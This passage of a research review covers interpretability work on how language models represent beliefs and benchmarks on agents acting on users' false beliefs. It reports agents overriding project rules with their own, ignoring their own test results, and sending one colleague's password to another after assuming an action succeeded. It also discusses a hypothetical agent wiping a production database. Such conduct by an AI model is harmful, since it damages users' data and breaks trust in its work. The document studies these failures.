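Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. Their best evidence comes from copying activations from a second run into the original. In the second run, they reversed the order and changed the drinks, so Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the end of the question. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which neither run would give by itself.

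Those earlier activations evidently contained something like "the first drink", which is tea in one story and beer in the other. If they had contained the word "tea", the answer would have been "tea". The researchers ran this experiment on 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, and also report results for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

When the story includes the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model performs an additional lookback. It gives that sentence its own marker, which it uses at later words to retrieve information about Carla. Because the story has only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what the model retrieves, though the results are consistent with Carla's ordering ID.

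In these stories, each character either filled a container or does not know what is in it, so the correct answer is the real contents or "unknown". Since no character is mistaken, the stories test who knows what more than they test false belief. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to a collection of stories in which characters have false beliefs, the same collection from which Zhu and colleagues took Noor's story.

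### One format for colours, separate switches for belief and reality

Steele and colleagues gave language models a belief and a conflicting fact about the same object: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The order of the two sentences varied at random, so a model could not succeed by always repeating the last colour. The model had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Given a few worked examples, the three main models gave the right colour at least 90% of the time.

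The researchers searched for a subspace that controlled the answer about Anna's belief, then used it on the question about reality. If models stored beliefs and facts in different ways, it should have had little effect there. In fact it worked nearly as well. They measured this as follows:

- transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of a random subspace) ÷ (effect on its own question − effect of a random subspace)

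A transfer of 1 means a subspace found with one question controls the other just as well, and 0 means it does no better than a random subspace.

| Model | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |

Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot, though it is perhaps easier to think of it as a format. Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model stores both colours in the same format, and nothing in that format marks which one is true. The result was similar when the test used materials instead of colours.

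Models use this format both for beliefs the text states and for beliefs they must infer. For example, a model must infer what Anna believes if she sees Ben paint the cup blue but misses someone repainting it red. In untuned models, a subspace found with one kind of belief controlled the other at 0.74 to 0.97 of its own range. But the two kinds arise differently. Changing which painter the observer saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of the cases where it had to infer the belief. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what someone saw never changed the model's answer.

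Something else must determine which colour the model reports, and the researchers found it at the end of the question. They took activations from a text about another object in another colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green", and copied a small part of them into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which models normally complete with the true colour, red. The answer became "blue", the colour that Anna believes the cup to be. If the copied part had contained a colour, the answer would have become "green". The copied part therefore makes the model report the believed colour, whatever that colour is.

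A second switch does the same for reality. Each switch changed the answer in all 90 test items on every model, and neither ever brought in the colour from the other text. The two switches use different directions. In the main runs, a switch used on the wrong question had at most 16% of the effect of the right one. The highest figure the researchers report for any run is 28%, just under the 30% limit they had set before testing the models other than Qwen.

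To check that models rely on these switches in ordinary runs, the researchers removed the switches instead of copying anything. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief switch cut accuracy on questions about belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality switch cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing the wrong switch or a random subspace had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, though its accuracy before any removal was only 60% on belief and 77% on reality. This is the strongest result in the paper because it answers the concern that the search had only found an artificial way to change the model's answers.

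In one control, copying a belief switch into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues trace this to slightly unusual activations in the texts they copied from.

In one Qwen model, a probe at the position of the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. This information lay outside the subspace that controlled the answer, so a study that looked only at the colour format would have found no difference between belief and reality. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) report a similar result. When Qwen3-32B reads descriptions of several characters in turn, its activations for one character also contain the traits of the previous one. The model uses this extra information to compare neighbouring characters,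 but not to answer a simple question such as which character is tall.

### Fiction, time and hypotheticals

A text can contrast reality with other things besides beliefs. A cup can be red in fact but green in a painting, blue yesterday or brown "if things were different". Philosophers of language usually use different logics for these contexts. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that they all involve the same operation, in which a speaker sets up a "mental space" and assigns properties to things within it.

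In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models treat these contexts alike. They searched for a subspace that controlled which colour a model reported in one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to others, including beliefs, paintings and statements about the past. The index in the table is calculated like the transfer score above.

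| Model | Answers changed in other kinds of context | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Random subspaces changed 28% to 38% of answers. The researchers decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as a shared mechanism. All three models reached this threshold on average, though the ranges for Qwen and Falcon3 extended below it. Subspaces found with paintings transferred less well than the others.

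Since belief and reality have separate switches but belief and fiction share one, the belief switch may partly be a general switch away from reality. It can't be only that, because when a text gives both Alice's past and present beliefs, larger models use a separate switch for each. Neither switch affects the model's answer about the other belief. The models write the colours from both beliefs in the same format. Steele and colleagues have not yet tested whether, for example, a belief and a painting in the same text would also have separate switches.

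### The colour reported and the colour used

The companion paper also separates what a model reports from what it reasons with. The text gives an object's colour and says that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. The model has to name the colour or say who gets the object. The experiment included separate searches for a subspace that controlled the model's colour answer and one that controlled its recipient answer.

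| Subspace found by changing | Qwen2.5-3B: colour changed | Qwen2.5-3B: recipient changed | Falcon3-3B: colour changed | Falcon3-3B: recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen, the researchers could change the colour the model reported without changing which person it gave the object to. In Falcon3, changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia could not apply the rule at all. Each figure comes from a single run with a single rule, so this is the most tentative of the main findings.

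If this result holds more widely, a model's correct answer about what Dana believes would not guarantee that it uses that belief to work out what she will do or what her instruction is for. But the experiment did not involve beliefs, so for now the result is only a reason to test reports and predictions separately.

### Small models and bare sentences

Most of the companion paper's results come from models with about 3 billion parameters, and the main results on belief come from models with 7 or 14 billion. This work requires access to a model's activations, which rules out the leading companies' closed models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models passed the researchers' accuracy checks on only one of five samples of items, although the transfer scores were similar in all five.

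The sentences are also very plain. One item in *mental spaces*, the set of test items that Steele released, is "In reality, the girl is green. In the painting, the girl is blue." In the one model the researchers tested, the belief switch still worked when they changed "believes" to "reckons" or "is convinced", so it is not tied to a single word. They have not tried the switch on ordinary prose.

A mechanism found in a model with 3 billion parameters may be only part of what larger, current models use. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", followed by one that swaps the names and replaces food with drinks, then asked what Bob prepares. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 struggled to answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that newer models have developed better ways of keeping track of who did what.

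### Old photographs and copied lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, also found that belief shares its machinery with other things. They worked with attention heads, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, and compared three tasks in which a record goes out of date:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. Where will she go to find it?
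- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Where does the picture show it?
- A Python program makes b a copy of the list a, then changes a. What does b contain?

In the control versions, the record is up to date because Alice sees the truck move or the photographer takes the picture afterwards. In the program, `b` is a second name for the same list instead of a copy, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`.

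One group of attention heads in the middle layers responded to whether the record was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads did this in all three tasks. The researchers could also steer answers about Alice with a direction calculated from photographs. This shifted the model's scores by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for a direction calculated from beliefs and 15.6 for one calculated from the Python programs. Directions transferred less well to the programs, where they had under 40% of the effect of the programs' own direction. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model also has mechanisms used only for beliefs.

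If models respect the names under which a person knows a thing, they need something more than the mechanism that beliefs and photographs share. Suppose that the status light on atlas, a server also called titan, was blue last week and is now red. A photograph from last week that shows atlas with a blue light also shows titan with a blue light, because they are the same machine. But Dana may think that the light on atlas is blue and have no opinion about titan. A mechanism that treated her belief just like the photograph would keep it separate from reality, but would also allow titan to be substituted for atlas.

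In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues found that the internal label for belief is no further from the label for hypotheticals than from the labels for other contexts. They count this as support for Fauconnier's view that opacity is a general result of how mental spaces connect to things. But they also state that their work "does not test referential opacity itself", because no item contains two terms for the same thing. This limits the support their finding gives Fauconnier, since two labels can be close together in a model's activations even if the model treats names differently in the two contexts.

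### The missing experiment

All these studies of belief vary an object's colour, contents or place, but the object never has a name that the believer would fail to recognise. The Python task has two names for one list, but it involves no believer. Wu and colleagues define opacity using the contrast between what Lois Lane believes about Superman and what she believes about Clark Kent, which requires both a believer and two names for the same person.

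A belief switch could not produce this contrast by itself. Suppose atlas and titan are two names for one server, whose light is red. Dana thinks they are two servers and believes that the light on atlas is blue and the light on titan is green. Switching from reality to Dana's belief rules out red, but choosing between blue and green requires the name used in the question.

Research on how models look things up suggests two ways they could handle two names for one thing. In the lookback account of Prakash and colleagues, the model matches markers for a character and an object. If "titan" received the same marker as "atlas", a model asked what Dana thinks of titan would retrieve what she thinks of atlas. If "titan" received its own marker, the model would avoid that mistake but would need some other link to apply facts about atlas to titan. Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind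 Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a thing and its attribute share an internal ID. Two names for one thing might likewise share an ID or have one each.

Models can also look things up by the word itself. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 pairs such as "Ann loves pie". For pairs in the middle of such a list, one small model relied on the name in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer, and order of appearance accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour. The researchers found a similar mixture in nine models. A model that looked up colours by name could give the right answers about Dana's two beliefs without representing anything about which identities she knows.

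The experiment should therefore use one object with two names and a believer who knows only one of the names. For example, a server called atlas is also called titan. Dana knows it only as atlas and thinks its light is blue, but the light is really red. In a second version, someone has told Dana that atlas is also called titan. The two questions are what colour the light is and what colour Dana would say if asked about the light on titan. Asking what she would say avoids the de re reading, on which she already believes of titan that its light is blue.

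| How the model might store the information | Dana's answer about titan if nobody has told her | Dana's answer about titan once she knows | Actual colour of the light on titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per machine | Blue (wrong) | Blue | Red |
| One record per name, never joined | Unknown | Unknown (wrong) | Unknown (wrong) |
| Names joined for facts, and for Dana only when she knows | Unknown | Blue | Red |

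The last column checks that the model has joined the two names, because the story gives the actual colour only for atlas.

If a model answered as in the bottom row, researchers could try the swap. They would copy a small part of the activations from a story in which Dana knows about the second name into one in which she doesn't, and look for a subspace that changes her answer about titan from "unknown" to "blue". In the story they copy from, she should think the light is green, so that a subspace that merely carried a colour would change her answer to "green" instead. The swap should not change her answer about atlas or the model's answer about the actual colour. It also should not change the model's answer about what last week's photograph shows, because a photograph of atlas shows titan whether or not Dana knows the name. A subspace that passed these checks would be evidence that the model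 represents which identities Dana knows, as well as what she believes.

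## How agents act on instructions that rest on false beliefs

A model might correctly report that Dana thinks the database atlas is retired and still wipe it when she tells it to, even though atlas is the production database. Experiments on a small model hinted at this gap between reporting a belief and acting on it, since researchers could change the colour the model reported without changing who it said should get the object. The gap matters most in agents, which are language models with tools to read files, run commands and change things for a user.

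In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 position paper by Riemer and colleagues, *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, on this difference between predicting a mental state and adapting to it. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to people. In most tests of it, a model only has to say what someone believes, so a good score doesn't show that the model would use the answer when it had to act.

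### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for the gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
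- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy for six of the 21 models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
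| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |

The awareness scores probably overstate the models' awareness, because the main character never knows the key fact and the right answer is always "no". Similarly, the right answer to KaBLE's belief-confirmation questions was always "yes". Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, came close to GPT-5 on awareness but did far worse than chance on behaviour.

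Some models had the information but did not use it. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the prompt of its own answer about what a person was aware of, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting the person's behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging it. Asking it to think step by step helped much less, raising the scores to 77.2% and 39.4%. GPT-4o reached only 42.2% at judging behaviour even with the reminder.

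One of GPT-4o's answers shows how step-by-step reasoning can overlook what a person doesn't know. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control, though nothing in the story suggests that the neighbour knew or suspected this.

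The judgement scores are harder to interpret. A model that labels Mary's purchase unreasonable may have failed to account for the fact that she can't see the mould, or it may have answered whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. GPT-4o gave the unexpected answer about 85% of the time, which seems more consistent with a different reading of the question than with confusion. KaBLE's questions about the user's own beliefs had a similar problem. Predicting whether Mary will pay is a less ambiguous test, but it doesn't show how a model acts on instructions, because Mary hasn't asked the model for anything.

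### The package that was not missing

BASIS, the benchmark that Ruan and colleagues built, is about users who do ask for something. In their main example, a user runs a Python program and gets an error message because Python can't find a package the program needs. A computer can have several Python environments, each with its own set of packages. The researchers describe the case using four elements:

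| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| The actual state | The package is on the computer, but the program is running in a different environment |
| What the user sees | The error message |
| What the user believes | The package is missing |
| What the user asks for | Reinstall the package |

An agent that does what the user asks will reinstall the package in the same place as before, and the error will come back. To achieve the user's underlying goal, the agent has to check which environment the program is using and switch to the right one.

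The benchmark has 390 cases of this general kind, in which the user's request rests on a belief–reality mismatch. They cover software (100), education (100), culture (70) and personal preferences (120). A model sees what the user saw and what the user asked for, but not the user's belief or the actual state. Ruan and colleagues compared two conditions:

- **Separate:** The model states the user's belief, describes the user's background and proposes a solution in three independent calls. When it proposes the solution, it can't see its other answers, and nobody has told it to consider what the user believes.
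- **Inference-guided:** In a single call, the model infers the user's belief and background and uses them to propose a solution.

Another language model graded each solution against a checklist written for that case. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose by 13.0 points in the inference-guided condition, the largest gain among the six models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gained about 5 points, although Claude did worse on personal preferences.

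A model might improve simply because the longer prompt makes it reason more. To check this, the researchers also gave models an ordinary instruction to think step by step. The table shows average solution scores, out of 100, for two models. For the last column, the researchers added ten turns of the user's earlier attempts to fix the problem.

| Model | Separate | Step by step | Inference-guided | Inference-guided, with ten turns |
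|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 26.0 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 20.7 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning accounts for very little of the gain. GPT-5.6-Sol still did 11.5 points better when told to infer the user's belief than when told to think step by step, and Qwen3.8-27B did 10.5 points better.

The improvement may not have come from inferring the belief. Telling a model to work out what a user believes also hints that the user may be wrong, and in BASIS the user always is. A prompt that made the model suspicious of every request would therefore not lower its score. Separating a grasp of the user's belief from general suspicion would require a control prompt, such as "check whether the request rests on a mistake", and cases where the user is right.

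The low scores in the left-hand columns could also be due to a lack of evidence. The researchers deliberately made what the user sees compatible with both the user's theory and the truth. With only an error message and a short request, a model can't know that the program is in the wrong environment, and BASIS gives it no way to check. The ten turns raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by about 31 points, more than twice as much as the instruction to infer the belief did. Those turns contain evidence about what the user thinks, but they also contain evidence about the facts, because the simulated computer responds according to its actual state.

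### Stating a belief and then adopting it

One BASIS case is a particularly clear example of the gap between inferring a belief and using it. A developer's web application connects to its database, but the dbshell command, which opens a separate database program, fails with a security certificate error. The developer thinks dbshell is looking for the certificate files in the wrong place and asks for the full file paths. In fact, dbshell never passes the certificate settings to the other program, so correcting the paths would not fix the error.

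Ruan and colleagues gave this case to Qwen3-8B before and after extra training. Both versions described the developer's belief correctly, so both would have passed a test that asked only what the developer believed. But the original version treated that belief as its own diagnosis and recommended converting the paths, while the trained version recommended passing the settings on. The researchers chose these two answers from several runs because the contrast was clear, so the case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

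The training raised Qwen3-8B's solution scores across the benchmark by 2.9 to 10.8 points, depending on the subject and the amount of history. However, it directly rewarded good solutions as well as accurate descriptions of beliefs, so the model may have become better at solving problems without making more use of the beliefs.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave models a user's belief and background. Solutions generally improved when this information described the actual user, and got worse on average when it described a user from another case. The models were therefore using the information when they were given it, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when reminded that Mary didn't know about the mould.

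### Mistaken instructions in real coding sessions

Invented cases can't show how often people give agents mistaken instructions. For that, Ruan and colleagues turned to SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. People with software engineering expertise read 100 sessions, each more than eight turns long, and judged whether the initial instruction was enough to complete the task. It was complete and correct in 53 sessions, incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14 and both incomplete and incorrect in nine. So about 47% of the instructions had some gap. The readers thought that following them literally would not have been sufficient in any of those 47 sessions. They sorted the agents' responses as follows:

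- In 22 sessions, the agent carried out the instruction literally.
- In 16, it asked about something ambiguous but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the problem.
- In nine, or 19.1%, it noticed the gap and adapted.

With only 47 sessions, the true rate of adapting could plausibly be from about 10% to 33%. The 47% is also not an estimate for coding requests in general, because the researchers left out short sessions, where the instructions may have been better or the tasks easier. The 19.1% covers all flawed instructions, not just those that rest on false beliefs. Only 23 of the 47 instructions contained something incorrect, while the rest just left something out, and Ruan and colleagues don't report how agents responded to each kind.

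The share of instructions judged incomplete depends on the definition. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also sampled 100 SWE-chat sessions and judged 56% of the initial instructions incomplete. Ruan and colleagues found 33%, counting the nine that were both incomplete and incorrect, even though the two teams share several members. Liu and colleagues counted an instruction as incomplete if important requirements appeared only later in the session. They also found that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from what had already happened, such as an error message.

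### Charging the customer twice

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TiGanEval, gives agents working projects in which they can look for such evidence. In the paper's running example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. A retry module would therefore charge customers twice, when the owner needs the shop to charge for each order exactly once.

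The example is close to the border between missing information and false belief. If the owner thinks the timed-out payments failed, that is a property error about those payments. If the owner has never considered what happens to them, the logs contain information the owner is missing.

The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that the finished work must meet. The agent can discover all five from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The owner's initial message covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in the rest. Liu and colleagues ran each agent in three conditions:

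| Condition | What the owner's message covers | What the researchers tell the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | At most two requirements | Treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and infer nothing further |
| Partial | At most two requirements | Treat the owner's messages as evidence, since the owner may be wrong about causes |
| Full | All five requirements | The same as in the partial condition |

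In the literal and partial conditions, an agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed attempt, a simulated owner describes one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice. An attempt succeeds only if it meets all five requirements, which a program checks. The table shows the success rates of four of the eight frontier models.

| Model | Literal, first attempt | Partial, first attempt | Partial, within four attempts | Full, first attempt |
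|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

For all eight frontier models, the first-attempt success rate was 53 to 67 points lower when the owner's message was partial instead of full. The models could evidently do most of the work, but with a partial message they often didn't find out what they needed to do.

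The all-or-nothing measure makes the loss look larger than a count of individual requirements would. An agent with a 70% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements would meet all five only 17% of the time. The loss in the share of requirements met was still large, at between 23 and 43 percentage points.

The prompt in the partial condition told agents that the owner might be wrong and that they should inspect the project, while the prompt in the literal condition told them not to infer anything. Neither condition shows what an agent does by default, when a user gives it an instruction without such guidance.

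Complaints from the owner helped mostly with the problem the owner had named. On their next attempt, the frontier models fixed 37% to 59% of the failures the owner had just reported, but they resolved at most 18% of the remaining problems before the owner mentioned them. In one task, the owner reports that a program sometimes finishes reading a response without releasing the connection. The actual requirement also covers reads that fail or that the program abandons halfway, but agents often fixed only the case in the complaint.

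The frontier models also kept more of their full-information performance on software tasks than on research tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because an agent can run software and see it fail, whereas in a research task it has to read the records to discover an unstated requirement, such as the range of a measurement. If they are right, Dana's instruction is one of the harder cases, because an agent can't safely test it by wiping atlas.

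### How often the agents followed a false belief

Most of TiGanEval's difficulty comes from missing information, not false beliefs. The owner usually hasn't mentioned a requirement, and often doesn't know about it. Some owners do have mistaken ideas. One proposes splitting database text at every comma, although some quoted values contain commas. But the loss of 53 to 67 points is for all tasks combined, so it doesn't measure how agents handle false beliefs.

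The best evidence on that comes from the researchers' audit of 100 failed attempts in the partial condition. They gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own | 25 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |
| A test the agent ran showed the problem, but it changed nothing | 21 |
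| The agent fixed the reported case and not the rule behind it | 11 |
| **The agent carried out the owner's wrong belief although the records contradicted it** | **10** |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |

In ten of these failures, the agent acted on a false belief despite contrary evidence and an explicit warning that the owner could be wrong. This doesn't mean that agents follow false beliefs 10% of the time, because the audit left out successful attempts and the paper doesn't report how many of the audited tasks involved a false belief. The audit also covered all twelve models in the study, including four small ones that rarely got far enough to be misled.

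Apart from breakdowns, the two most common causes of failure were that agents ignored the project's rules and that they ignored the results of their own tests. Neither involved trusting the owner too much, so better tracking of the owner's beliefs would not have prevented those failures.

### Wrong diagnoses and wrong edits

Another way to study false beliefs is to add one to a task that models can otherwise do. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took software problems that at least three of five models had solved and added a plausible but wrong explanation of the cause. They let an agent explore the code until it had found the relevant information, then asked various models what they would do next.

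One example is modelled on a real report about f1_score, a function that measures how well a program sorts items into categories. A user wanted an average over selected categories but got an average over all of them. The user thought this happened whenever the selection included category 0, but the function was ignoring the selection altogether. The agent accepted the user's diagnosis and wrote a special rule for category 0, which left the fault in place.

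Of the eleven models that Zhang and colleagues could test on every case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was misled least often, in 20% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B most often, in 49%, with GPT-4o at 35%. In one case, an agent repeated the user's false claim that the code did not handle a certain type of data and wrote an unnecessary fix, even though it had already seen code that handled that data correctly.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier. The rates are approximate because Zhang and colleagues counted a model as misled if it gave an empty response. They also didn't test the same moments without the false diagnosis, so it isn't clear how much of the error the diagnosis caused.

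*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) did include that comparison. While an agent worked on a software task, a simulated user changed a few lines of the relevant code in a way that conflicted with the task, and sent a message about the change. The researchers kept only edits that also broke the standard solution, so the agent could not succeed by ignoring them.

Across nine models and 200 tasks, the edits reduced the solve rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code remained at the end.

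An agent might have kept the code because it shared the user's mistake, because it never noticed the edit, or because it noticed the conflict and deferred to the user. All three lead to the same result, but only the first is a failure to separate the user's belief from the facts. Tan and colleagues found signs of both missed edits and deference in the run records.

The small losses of the strongest models suggest that a capable agent can often recover from a user's mistake about code when the task makes clear what the code should do. They don't show that it would recover from a mistake that no test would reveal.

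### Which kinds of mistake researchers have tested

The studies divide unevenly among the three kinds of mistaken instruction.

| Kind of mistake | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Identity error | Arguably the missing-package example in BASIS |
| Property error | The certificate case and others in BASIS; the false diagnoses in MIRAGE-Bench; the conflicting edits in SWE-Touch; ten of the audited failures in TiGanEval |
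| Missing information | Most of TiGanEval; the stories in SimpleToM; 24 of the 47 flawed instructions that Ruan and colleagues found in SWE-chat |

The missing-package example could count as an identity error because the user seems to mistake the environment that contains the package for the one that runs the program. Dana makes a similar mistake when she attaches the ticket about boreas to atlas. But Ruan and colleagues describe the user's mistake as a belief that the package is missing, which is a property error. They report results by subject area rather than by kind of mistake, so their scores don't show whether one kind is harder for models.

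None of these studies reports a result for identity errors alone. The other benchmarks that Liu and colleagues compare with TiGanEval probably don't either. By their count, only two of the 13 include instructions or edits that could mislead an agent. These are SWE-Touch and HiL-Bench, which uses contradictory specifications.

MIRAGE-Bench contains an identity error made by the agent rather than the user. The agent has to send separate messages about passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. After writing to Mike, it tries to open its conversation with Mark and fails. It assumes it succeeded and sends Mark's information to Mike.

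Results for property errors may not carry over to a user's identity errors. When a user misdiagnoses a fault in a function, the agent is looking at the right function, and testing it can expose the mistake. But Dana might ask an agent to wipe atlas without knowing that atlas is the production database. The machine exists, she has permission and the command works. The warning sign is in a record about the production database, which she didn't mention. The agent has to recognize that both names refer to the same machine while remembering that Dana doesn't know this.

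Researchers could test this by building a simulated network that contains both atlas and boreas, having Dana ask for atlas to be wiped, and checking which machines still have their data afterwards. They would also need cases in which atlas really is the retired machine, because otherwise an agent that objected to every deletion would seem to have noticed Dana's mistake. If an agent destroyed the data, researchers could separately ask it whether Dana would agree that she wants the production database wiped. Its answer would show whether it had misunderstood her or had understood her and failed to use what it knew.

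### Simulated users and model judges

BASIS used language models at nearly every stage. One wrote the users' false beliefs and another checked the cases. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists, and Qwen3.8-27B, also one of the models tested, graded the answers. Human graders agreed with Qwen on 83% to 87% of a sample of 300 answers, so its grades are not arbitrary. But Qwen could still favor answers that discuss the user's mistake at length, and the inference-guided prompt encourages such answers.

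The simulated users in BASIS are also unusually stubborn. The prompt used to generate their histories required every action to follow from the false belief, and did not allow them to abandon the belief straight away when a fix failed. Real people change their minds, try things at random and have several theories at once. Their beliefs are probably harder to infer, so the large benefit from ten turns of history may be smaller with real users.

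MIRAGE-Bench used the same model, o4-mini, to write the false diagnoses, choose when to stop the agent and judge the responses. Its judgments matched those of human judges on about 76% of a sample of 160 responses from across the benchmark. With that much disagreement, small differences between models mean little, though the difference between 20% and 49% is probably real.

TiGanEval and SWE-Touch avoid this problem because programs check whether the finished work does what it should. Their weakness is the simulated user. In TiGanEval, GPT-5.6-Terra plays the owner and turns a prepared description of a failure into a message. When the researchers regenerated and read 150 of these messages, 96% conveyed what the owner had seen and nothing more. That makes the experiment repeatable, but it also means the simulated owner reports failures more accurately than many real owners, who might misreport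 what happened or blame the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated owner doesn't reproduce more complicated behaviour of this kind.

Only the SWE-chat annotations concern real users. The readers who annotated the transcripts had to infer what each developer believed, and nobody asked the developers, so these judgements are uncertain. The transcripts do record what the agents did. In 38 of the 47 sessions with a flawed instruction, the agent either carried it out as written or asked questions that did not correct the user's mistaken view.

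## When an agent should comply, ask or correct

To judge how an agent handled a mistaken instruction, we need a view of what it should have done. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He meant this de dicto. In his example, a system thinks its operator likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is.

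Let W(x) mean "the operator wants the system to do x" and D(x) mean "the system does x". The definition has two readings:

- De dicto: the system is trying to make it true that ∃x (W(x) ∧ D(x))
- De re: ∃x (W(x) ∧ the system is trying to make it true that D(x))

The de dicto line is true of the system that buys apples, but the de re line is false because the operator wants it to buy oranges and it isn't trying to.

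The definition concerns motives, so an aligned system may still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about its operator's tastes. If an agent wiped atlas for Dana without knowing that atlas was the production database, it would still be aligned in this sense. Christiano treats the missing knowledge as a matter of competence. Having it would make the agent a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Critics replied that this moves serious problems, such as finding out what people really value, into a category that sounds less urgent. The agent's good motives also wouldn't prevent Dana's company from losing its data.

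The definition is harder to apply to an agent that knows what atlas is. Both "trying" and "wants" create opacity, and Christiano's remark about the de dicto reading settles only how to read "trying". We still have to say what Dana wants. She wants atlas wiped but does not want the production database wiped, so an agent might fit the definition whether it wiped atlas or refused. Christiano thought that "what the operator wants" needed more clarification than "trying" did.

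### What an agent could follow instead of the words

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an agent could follow, and they give different results for Dana.

| What the agent follows | The agent does ... | Result for "wipe atlas" |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I instruct it to do | Wipe atlas |
| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | Conflict: Dana intends to have atlas wiped and to keep the production database running |
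| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour reveals I prefer | Unclear without knowing what she believes |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | Wipe boreas and leave atlas alone |
| Interests | what is best for me, objectively speaking | Probably the same as for informed preferences |

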